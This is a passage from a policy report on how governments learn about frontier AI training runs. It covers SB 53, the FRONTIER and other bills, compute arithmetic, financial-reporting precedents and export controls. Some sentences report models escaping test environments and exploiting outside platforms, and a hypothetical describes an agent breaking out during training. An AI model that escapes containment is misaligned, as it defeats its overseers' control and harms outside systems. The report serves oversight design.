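SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but there is very little evidence of how well companies comply. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of incident reports until January 2027. That summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. By early December 2026, the office did not appear to have published a count of the incident reports or quarterly summaries it had received.

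On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from the state's advisers for strengthening California's law. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

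*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reaches a similar judgement. It presents the law as a way to generate evidence. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies then check the claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

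None of this shows that companies are breaking the law. Even if developers reported every incident that meets the narrow definition, the state might have received hardly any reports in a year with many break-ins. A low count in January would be equally consistent with full compliance and with concealment, so the state would need another source to tell them apart. SB 53 provides one by letting members of the public report incidents to the same office, and victims such as Hugging Face have good reason to do so.

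### The voluntary federal route

The federal government has relied on agreements since Biden's order was revoked. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* identifies as Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

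This access lets officials test what a finished or nearly finished model does. Companies do not have to tell them about the training run that produced it, and can legally decline to take part.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force", which Trump set up to deal with superintelligence, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

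An auditor inside the company could learn much more than a regulator who reads quarterly summaries. How much the public benefits depends on what the auditor may examine and whom the auditor may tell. A voluntary accord doesn't settle either question by law, and no statutory fine enforces the deadline. The administration has other ways to press companies. It used export controls against two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year, and Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise its current approach. Companies may therefore feel pressure to comply even though the accord is voluntary. They cannot know in advance what officials will expect, and officials have no settled right to any particular document.

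### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several bills that would replace this with legal duties, none of which had passed. The most detailed on reporting is the FRONTIER Act in its July version. Its sponsors took it from a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it seven weeks after that draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes. (The draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models.) The bill divides developers into tiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives them as follows:

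- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also register, publish a risk framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
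- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must also give a licensed independent verifier access to its unredacted records at any time.

Fines for breaching the reporting duties can reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that hides an incident for a month could therefore owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years covers some companies that California's threshold of $500 million a year does not. A laboratory with no sales would still not have to report on internal use. The July text also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to do so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing.

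Representative Lori Trahan issued a revised summary on 19 November. It keeps the idea of independent verifiers but, unlike the July bill, would leave stricter state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

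MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. These evaluators could learn of a planned training run even if the company gave no notice, provided the company gave them access to the people planning it. SAFE would also let the government's testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs" to development. Computing is one of those inputs, and the centre could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing about runs in advance. Most of these measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

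Two weeks before the draft, the sponsors had published an outline that included mandatory incident reports and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Two narrower bills would let the federal government collect information that the incident laws do not cover. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, the developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act concerns the share of AI research now done by AI systems. Federal evaluators could request a developer's own estimates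 of the work its systems complete without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

One proposal, from a developer, does cover the period before training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models. An assessment is more work for the company than a notice, and the regulator learns nothing from it unless the law requires the company to submit it.

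### One run and its regulators

Suppose that an American developer plans a model with a trillion parameters (N = 10^12) and 30 trillion tokens of training data (D = 3 × 10^13). The usual formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer has 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at an average of 40% of that speed. Together they perform 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10^24 per day. The run takes 26 days. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 after about a day and a half, and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 14.5 days.

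In this example, the board approves the run on 1 March 2027, and training lasts from 1 to 27 June. Staff start using the model internally on 10 July, outside partners and customers get it on 1 September, and nothing goes wrong. The table shows the latest date on which each government body would first hear of the run or the model if the company takes all the time it is allowed.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Position of the run |
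|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the company does its sums when the board decides | Knowing that the model will pass 10^25 | 15 March | 78 days before the start |
| AI Act, if it does them on the eve of training | The same | 14 June | Half finished |
| US quarterly reports (never in force) | A plan to train within six months | 15 April | 47 days before the start |
| California SB 53 | A risk assessment of internal use | 30 September, if it reports at the end of each quarter | Finished for three months |
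| New York RAISE Act | An incident | No report | |
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | The company's own offer of access | 2 August, if it offers the full 30 days | Finished for five weeks |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The planned release | 2 August, to allow 30 days for review | Finished for five weeks |

Only the AI Act and the abandoned American proposal can produce a notice before training begins. The gap between the two European dates depends on when the company "knows". Assembling 200,000 chips requires a budget, and the budget contains the numbers in the formula. A company that claims it did the calculation only on 31 May will therefore not be very convincing, but the Commission would have to obtain its internal plans to refute the claim.

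The American proposal also had a weakness, because it collected plans only once a quarter. If the board had approved the run on 10 April instead of 1 March, the developer's first report would have been due on 15 July, 18 days after training ended. The cluster's peak speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second is twice the threshold for reporting large clusters, so that duty would probably have filled the gap unless the operator had already owned the chips for years.

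If a foreign developer had rented the same chips from an American cloud company, the cloud company, not the developer, would have had to report. For a contract signed on 1 April, the report would have been due on 16 April.

Suppose instead that an agent built on an early copy of the model gets out of its test environment on 20 June, staff discover it on 22 June, and the event meets both states' definitions. The developer would have to report it to New York by 25 June, with two days of training left, and to California by 7 July, after the run has ended.

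An earlier incident, on 11 June, might not have to be reported, because the run has used only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by then. California's law and the July FRONTIER bill both define a frontier model as one that a developer "trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both count a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, but a reportable incident has to involve a frontier model, and a lawyer could argue that none existed on 11 June. Adding a few words about the planned training total to the definition of a frontier model would settle this.

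### Checking a declared figure

Developers are most tempted to make a false declaration near a threshold. Suppose the developer in the example tells a regulator it used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the true amount and just below the American threshold. The regulator can check that figure against several kinds of evidence.

The cloud bill is the easiest record to get if the company rents its chips. It would show 200,000 chips for 625 hours, or 125 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the false figure implies that they ran at 20% of peak speed and the true one implies 40%. Both rates are believable, but only the false figure's rate falls within the 15–35% range that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining. A bill gives an upper limit on the compute, which will expose a company that falsely claims to have trained a small model with a small cluster.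 It can't show which side of a nearby threshold a run fell on. A company that reserves chips for a year at a flat price may not have a bill that shows when it used them.

Electricity use gives a similar ceiling and is harder to disguise. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the cluster draws 280 megawatts and uses 175 gigawatt-hours over the run. The utility's meter would show that somebody used a very large machine for most of June, even if the company reported nothing. It would not show whether the machine was training a model, because chips also draw a lot of power when they run models to answer users' questions. Energy use also gives only a rough measure of the number of operations, because many chips can do about twice as many operations per second for roughly the same power if the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16.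 The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but annual totals would not reveal a 26-day run.

For a closer estimate, the regulator needs the developer's own records. The regulator can work out N from the size of the weights file, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. But many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. If a tenth were active, a model with the same file size and training data would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and far below the American one. The regulator therefore has to see the model's design as well as the size of the file.

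D is harder to establish. Training software logs how many tokens it has processed and how long each step took, and it saves copies of the weights along the way. Dividing the tokens by the hours gives a speed, which should match the number of chips and the electricity used. An auditor can also restart training from one saved copy, using the data the developer says came next, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. A developer that reported half its true token count would have to alter the logs, the saved copies and the list of data consistently. It would also need the engineers who watched the run to keep quiet, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report a serious danger.

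A regulator would therefore benefit from separate reports from the cloud company or the utility, and from the power to request the developer's records afterwards. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to request records. Independent audits, like those that begin in Illinois in 2028, could serve the same purpose if the auditors check the developer's computing as well as its safety procedures.

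The size of the penalty affects how much of this checking is necessary. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the example run costs $250 million. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.4% of that. A company might pay such a fine without changing its plans, although the publicity would hurt it more. The FRONTIER bill's fine of $1 million a day is about a tenth of the run's daily cost. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be much larger, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

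### What a correct report leaves out

Even an accurate figure for training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If developers hand more of their research to AI systems, the figure will also not show how much of that work people still supervise, so the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act calls for different numbers.

A company can report an incident only after noticing it. In the Medicare case, every deadline described here would have started only when OpenAI found the intrusion, up to 54 days after it happened.

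When a regulator receives no notice in a given quarter, it may struggle to tell whether nobody planned a run, a company misjudged its compute, or a company chose not to report. The Commission can designate a model that a developer failed to report, but it first has to learn that the model exists. This is easy if the model is on sale, but if a company trains it abroad and doesn't release it, the Commission would have to rely on a leak, a foreign regulator or electricity-use data.

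## What reporting rules in finance have achieved

Financial regulators have required reports on private activity for decades, long enough for auditors and economists to measure what the reports achieved. Four American reporting regimes resemble the AI rules closely enough to learn from. They cover derivatives trades, private investment funds, bank customers suspected of crime, and money that Americans hold in foreign banks.

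### Derivatives trades

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Before 2008, banks arranged most derivatives, including the large class called swaps, privately with each other and with customers. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the insurer AIG needed a rescue, regulators could not work out who owed what to whom. The leaders of the G20 countries agreed on principles for reform a year later. *Speech by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (O'Malia, 2013) traces many of the American rules back to those principles. O'Malia was then at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps in the United States.

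The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires one party to each swap, usually the dealer, to report the swap's terms to a trade repository, a company that keeps a database of trades for regulators. The CFTC could then, in principle, add up a bank's trades and spot a dangerous position before the bank failed.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on such a position after a trader in its London office, nicknamed the "London Whale", dealt in credit derivatives on a huge scale. In March 2013, less than three months after dealers began reporting, O'Malia (2013) admitted in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank* that his staff "currently cannot find the London Whale in the current data files".

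The CFTC had told dealers what to report but not in what format, so more than 70 dealers sent data in more than 70 formats, each based on the dealer's internal systems. The CFTC asked for over a thousand fields on each swap, and dealers left many of them empty. None of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing, even though it was receiving reports of only thousands of swaps a day.

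JPMorgan made the Whale's trades before the reporting duty began on 31 December 2012, as *Making the CFTC's Surveillance Work* (O'Malia, 2013) explained a month later. People sometimes wrongly say that the trades sat unread in the database while the bank lost its money. While the position was growing to more than $150 billion, the CFTC could see only the part that had gone through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. The Whale is therefore an argument for trade reporting, but also a warning about it, because even with reports the CFTC still could not have found another position like it.

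The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also supervised JPMorgan and had examiners inside the bank. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses concluded in 2013 that the office had failed to notice when data on the London unit went missing from the bank's regular reports. This is a discouraging precedent for any regulator that hopes to learn something from an AI developer's failure to report.

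Improvement was slow. More than a year after reporting began, O'Malia still said that the CFTC could not use the data to measure risk, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*. The CFTC's detailed standard format took effect only in December 2022, ten years after the first reports. Regulators had more success with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that is unique to each company and the same in every database.

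The code made it possible to measure the market properly. In *Introducing ENNs* (2018), Haynes, Roberts and colleagues at the CFTC took interest-rate swaps with a face value of $179 trillion and cancelled out opposite positions between the same two parties, which left about $15 trillion, or 8%. To do this, they needed to know which trades belonged to the same pair of companies.

The CFTC also publishes some trade details without naming the parties. *Does Dodd-Frank Affect OTC Transaction Costs and Liquidity?* (Loon and Zhong, 2016), a peer-reviewed study of credit derivatives, found that trading became easier after publication began. This helped traders, but it is not evidence that regulators prevented any failures.

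The collapse of Archegos, an American investment firm, in March 2021 suggests that reporting rules still had gaps. Archegos had built enormous positions through swaps on shares, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. The SEC's reporting rule for these swaps did not take effect until that November. European rules did cover some of the trades, and the EU's markets authority used those reports to trace how the positions had grown, but it did so in 2022, after Archegos's banks had lost their money.

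### Private funds and Form PF

Hedge funds and other private funds told regulators very little before 2008, although some had borrowed enough to endanger the banks that lent to them. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore required their managers to report. Since 2012, SEC-registered managers with at least $150 million in private funds have filed a confidential Form PF. Most file once a year, while those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter. They report what the funds own, how much they have borrowed and from whom.

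The form is best known for its use in explaining the panic of March 2020, when even US government bonds became hard to sell. In *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021) used the filings to measure hedge funds' exposure to these bonds more precisely than any public source would have allowed. Hedge funds had doubled their exposure in two years, to $2.4 trillion, and in March the average fund that traded the bonds cut its exposure by almost 20%.

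But managers had 60 days after the end of a quarter to file, so regulators didn't get the figures for March until the end of May, and the Federal Reserve had to act without them. The SEC has since required large hedge fund managers to report severe losses and similar trouble within 72 hours, which is also New York's deadline for AI incidents.

The SEC has not always known who was failing to file. In 2018 it fined 13 managers $75,000 each for missing filings over several years. It could find them by comparing the forms it had received with its list of registered managers, a check that a regulator without such a list cannot make.

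In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted changes to Form PF, partly to reduce errors and make managers' answers comparable. Derivatives data needed the same kind of repair for ten years. Managers still do not have to comply with the changes. The agencies have moved the compliance date from March 2025 to June 2025, then to October 2025, October 2026 and now July 2027, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). In April 2026 they also proposed to drop some questions and raise the filing threshold significantly. The law firm Morgan Lewis says this would exempt a significant percentage of filers, as reported in Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* (2026).

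The agencies say the delay saves managers from paying for changes that may never take effect, though many have already paid much of the initial cost. They also concede that regulators will not have the new information if markets run into serious trouble before July 2027. In a statement that FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reproduces, Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, accused the SEC of using the September 2025 delay to buy time to write the changes "out of existence".

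### Suspicious activity reports

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were moving cash through American banks and into secret foreign accounts without leaving a trail investigators could follow. For years afterwards, banks that suspected a crime sent referral forms to several agencies, which had no shared database. In 1996 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, replaced the referral forms with one form and one shared database.

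A bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of detecting a transaction of $5,000 or more that it suspects involves crime. The bank may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for filing. According to FinCEN's review of the 2023 fiscal year, American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports that year, or roughly 12,600 a day.

It is hard to find out how many of the reports were useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Their software and staff produced about 16 million alerts in a year, from which they filed 640,000 reports. At the median institution, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 institutions, law enforcement made about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts.

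The banks would like to file less, and the 4% figure probably understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can search the database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies in 2020. It estimated that 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, often to identify new suspects. These reports cover large cash transactions as well as suspicious ones. Most investigators can find the database useful even if most of the reports in it never matter to anyone. In 2022 the GAO criticised the Justice Department for keeping poor statistics on how the reports are used.

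Banks over-report because the penalties are lopsided. Let c be the cost of filing a report, F the penalty for wrongly failing to file, and p the chance that the regulator later penalises the omission. Filing is cheaper whenever

p × F > c

If a report costs $500 and the penalty for failing to file is $1 million, a bank should file whenever the chance of being penalized for not filing is above 1 in 2,000. Filing a useless report costs it only the $500. Penalties can be much larger. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to American authorities after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

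In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) used a formal model to show that raising the fine for failing to report (F) can make enforcement worse. Beyond some point, banks report everything, and investigators can no longer tell from a report whether the bank was worried. He suggests lowering fines and even charging banks a fee for each report.

### FATCA and accounts abroad

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities. It paid $780 million and agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. The US government got this information by threatening to prosecute UBS, which it could hardly do to every bank in the world.

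Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) the following year. It requires foreign banks to look for American account holders and report their names, taxpayer numbers, balances and income. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% and send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Almost every large bank owns American securities, so refusing would be very expensive.

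Many countries' privacy laws prohibited banks from handing over this information, so the United States signed agreements with more than 100 governments. Under most of these agreements, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data on. The United States obtained records held abroad without sending anyone to collect them, by making reporting a condition of access to its market.

Several estimates of the effect exist:

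- De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, found that investment in American shares from tax havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion. They take this as a sign that fewer Americans were investing at home through secret foreign accounts. They also found more investment in houses and art, which banks do not report under FATCA.
- Johannesen, Reck and colleagues (2023), in *The Offshore World According to FATCA*, used the banks' reports to count what Americans held abroad in 2018. They found about $4 trillion, almost half of it in tax havens. Much of this is perfectly legal, and the study measures wealth that became visible, not tax recovered.
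- Congress's tax staff forecast in 2010 that the law would raise $8.7 billion over ten years. This was a prediction, and the later studies do not confirm it.

The IRS took a long time to use the reports it obtained under FATCA. In 2018 the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and still was not ready to enforce it. A year later the GAO found that many foreign banks had left out taxpayer numbers or given wrong ones, so the IRS could not match their reports to tax returns. FATCA may still have deterred tax evasion in those years, because Americans with hidden accounts could not know how badly the matching worked.

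### Would the same conditions hold for AI training?

Reports were most useful when regulators could tell which ones concerned the same company or person, could load them into a single system, and had staff to read them. They were more reliable when someone other than the subject also reported. AI training meets some of these conditions more easily than finance does, but getting reports from someone other than the subject is particularly difficult.

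| Regime | Who reports on whom | Second report to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | A dealer on its own trades | From the other party in the EU, usually none in the US | Incompatible formats |
| Form PF | A manager on its own funds | Rarely | Late figures |
| Suspicious activity | A bank on its customers | None as a rule | Too many reports |
| FATCA | A foreign bank on its American customers | The customer's tax return | Missing taxpayer numbers |
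| AI training | A developer on its own runs | From the cloud company, if the developer rents its chips | Judging what a report means |

The handful of developers are easy to tell apart, but their models are harder to track because engineers restart failed runs, train several versions from one saved copy, and rename models at release. A regulator could assign a number to each planned run and require the developer to quote it in every later report on that run or any model descended from it. If a cloud company had to quote the same number, the regulator could match its report to the developer's. The legal entity identifier would help with foreign subsidiaries and resellers of computing capacity, whose ownership can be obscure.

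Formats are also a smaller problem for AI training reports, because an official can read 15 of them in 15 layouts, which nobody could do with swap reports. Definitions matter more, because reports in the same format are still misleading if one developer counts the computing used for synthetic data and another doesn't. The CFTC should have settled such questions before the first reports arrived, and an AI regulator could settle them in a single meeting with a few companies.

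An AI regulator would have a different staffing problem from FinCEN's. FinCEN gets millions of fairly simple reports, while an AI regulator might get a few dozen a year, each of which takes an expert to understand. A government could hire ten such experts, though not thousands, and they would be among its most expensive employees.

The number of incident reports could rise sharply. If a report costs $50,000 in staff time and the FRONTIER bill's fines for concealing an incident for a month reach $30 million, filing is cheaper whenever the chance of being penalised is above 1 in 600. A company that runs billions of tests will have many cases where it is unclear whether a report is required. But unlike a bank, which reports secretly on its customers, a developer reports on its own mistakes, and may fear lawsuits and bad publicity far more than the paperwork. Developers could well report too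 many trivial incidents and still withhold the embarrassing ones.

Tax reporting works much better when someone other than the taxpayer also reports the income. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Denmark, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011), in which researchers worked with the tax authority to audit thousands of randomly chosen people. They found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank had also reported, and a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the IRS estimated that in 2014–2016 people failed to report 6% of income when others also reported most of it, and 55% when others reported little or none.

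A developer that rents its chips is in roughly the position of the Danish employee, provided the cloud company also has to report, while one that owns its data centre is more like a self-employed plumber paid in cash. Google designs its own chips and trains its models on them in buildings it owns, so no other company sees the whole arrangement, though the electricity supplier and the builders see parts of it. Even when a developer rents, the check may not be fully independent, because some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic.

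FATCA suggests that a country can make the second party report, even if it is abroad, by making something it needs depend on reporting. The withholding tax worked because the United States controlled payments from American investments at their source and almost no foreign bank could do without them. Advanced chips give similar leverage over foreign data centres, but only while buyers cannot get them elsewhere.

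### FINRA and an AI counterpart

One answer to the shortage of experts is to have the industry pay for them. American stockbrokers already have an industry-funded regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private, non-profit organisation, but a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join and pay its fees. FINRA sets the exams that brokers must pass, writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The SEC must approve its rules, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

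FINRA can pay for technology that many public agencies cannot. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that FINRA searches exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) for fraud and has used machine learning to do this since it moved to the cloud about a decade ago.

FINRA's record as a watchdog is mixed. In 2009 a committee it had set up found that FINRA staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before it collapsed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public register and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Outsiders could use the register to find repeat offenders, yet many of them were still working in the industry.

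#### The plan of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would pay for it, independent experts would sit on its board, and the leading companies would have to submit new models for review before selling them. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan along these lines. According to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, and the new body would report to the SEC. Developers had complained that the government's recent interventions, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models, were unpredictable, and a standing regulator would at least tell them the rules in advance.

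The case for an industry-funded AI regulator like FINRA rests heavily on expertise. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. Such a body could offer salaries closer to those at the companies it inspects.

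Critics doubted that a self-regulatory body for AI would be independent. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) allows such bodies a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone. This objection is stronger for AI than for stockbroking. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little fee income. An AI body might get most of its budget from five or six companies, so losing one would cut its income substantially.

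It would probably also need an act of Congress. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) points out that federal law authorised FINRA, and that AI companies that agreed on common rules without a similar law could be accused of running a cartel. David Sacks, an influential technology adviser to Trump, was already making that accusation. Hassabis had lent the accusation some support by suggesting that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development if safety work fell behind.

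The administration circulated a draft executive order among officials, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had taken their concerns to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July.

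Trump chose the voluntary accord of 29 September instead. It uses some of the methods of financial regulation, including internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of the board. On 3 December the signatories agreed to aim for a first meeting of those committees by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no equivalent of FINRA to inspect the companies' controls or expel a company that ignores them, and no equivalent of the SEC to oversee such a body.

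Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). In October he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports from developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

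## Rules on where chips, training and model weights may be

Unlike reporting rules and audits, export controls limit where a developer can train, even if no law requires it to train at home. A developer can train only where it has enough advanced chips, and American companies design most of these chips, so the US government can influence where frontier training happens by deciding which countries may receive them. It can also require a licence to send trained model weights abroad.

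The two main American rules of this kind, from January 2025 and November 2026, do not require developers to train in the United States. The EU's AI Act and the plan Australia announced in November do not require domestic training either. The 2025 American rule came closer to requiring it, but companies never had to comply.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last week of Biden's presidency. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to the preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has since rescinded most of it. The rule is still an example of what a location rule can contain, but there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

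A fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the aim as making sure "that we do not offshore this critical technology". The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, divided the world for this purpose:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan, could trade advanced chips among themselves with few limits.
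- China and other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect a refusal.
- All remaining countries had a quota for 2025–2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. One of Nvidia's H100 chips counts for about 16,000 units, so the quota was worth roughly 50,000 of them.

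A compute provider based in the United States or an allied country could avoid applying for a licence for each shipment by becoming a "universal validated end user". It could then build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it had to limit the share of its computing power in the quota countries to 25% in total and 7% in any one of them. An American provider also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

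#### One million chips

All three percentages are shares of the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. If every chip has the same TPP, they are also shares of the number of chips. An American provider with one million such chips could have had up to 500,000 outside the United States, including up to 250,000 in quota countries and up to 70,000 in any single quota country. The 25% limit is sometimes called a 75% rule because at least 750,000 of the chips had to be in the United States or allied countries.

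To use every allowance in full, the provider would have needed at least four quota countries:

| Location | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
| Norway and Japan | 250,000 | 25% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 70,000 | 7% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 40,000 | 4% |

This provider could not have added any chips in the Emirates without also expanding elsewhere. For each chip in a quota country, it needed more than 13 outside that country. To have 80,000 chips in the Emirates, it would have needed about 1.14 million in total (80,000 / 0.07).

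Faster chips would have used up the allowance sooner. If the chips going to the Emirates were twice as fast as the rest of a million-chip fleet, the limit would have been about 36,000 chips.

The limits applied to the chips a company owned, regardless of how it used them. The provider in the table could have met the 50% limit without doing any frontier training in the United States, for example by using all its American chips to serve customers and training its next model in Norway.

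#### Training and weights

Separately, the rule barred a validated provider from training a controlled model, "in whole or in part", in a quota country without permission, and from renting its chips to a company based in such a country to train one. Because of the words "in part", a developer could not have split a run between Texas and Abu Dhabi. Fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25% as many operations as the original training. A developer could have argued that this exception covered reinforcement learning, which took 17% of compute in the pipeline described earlier, and moved that stage to the Gulf.

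The text explicitly allowed providers to serve customers from quota countries by offering access to models over the internet and renting out chips for inference.

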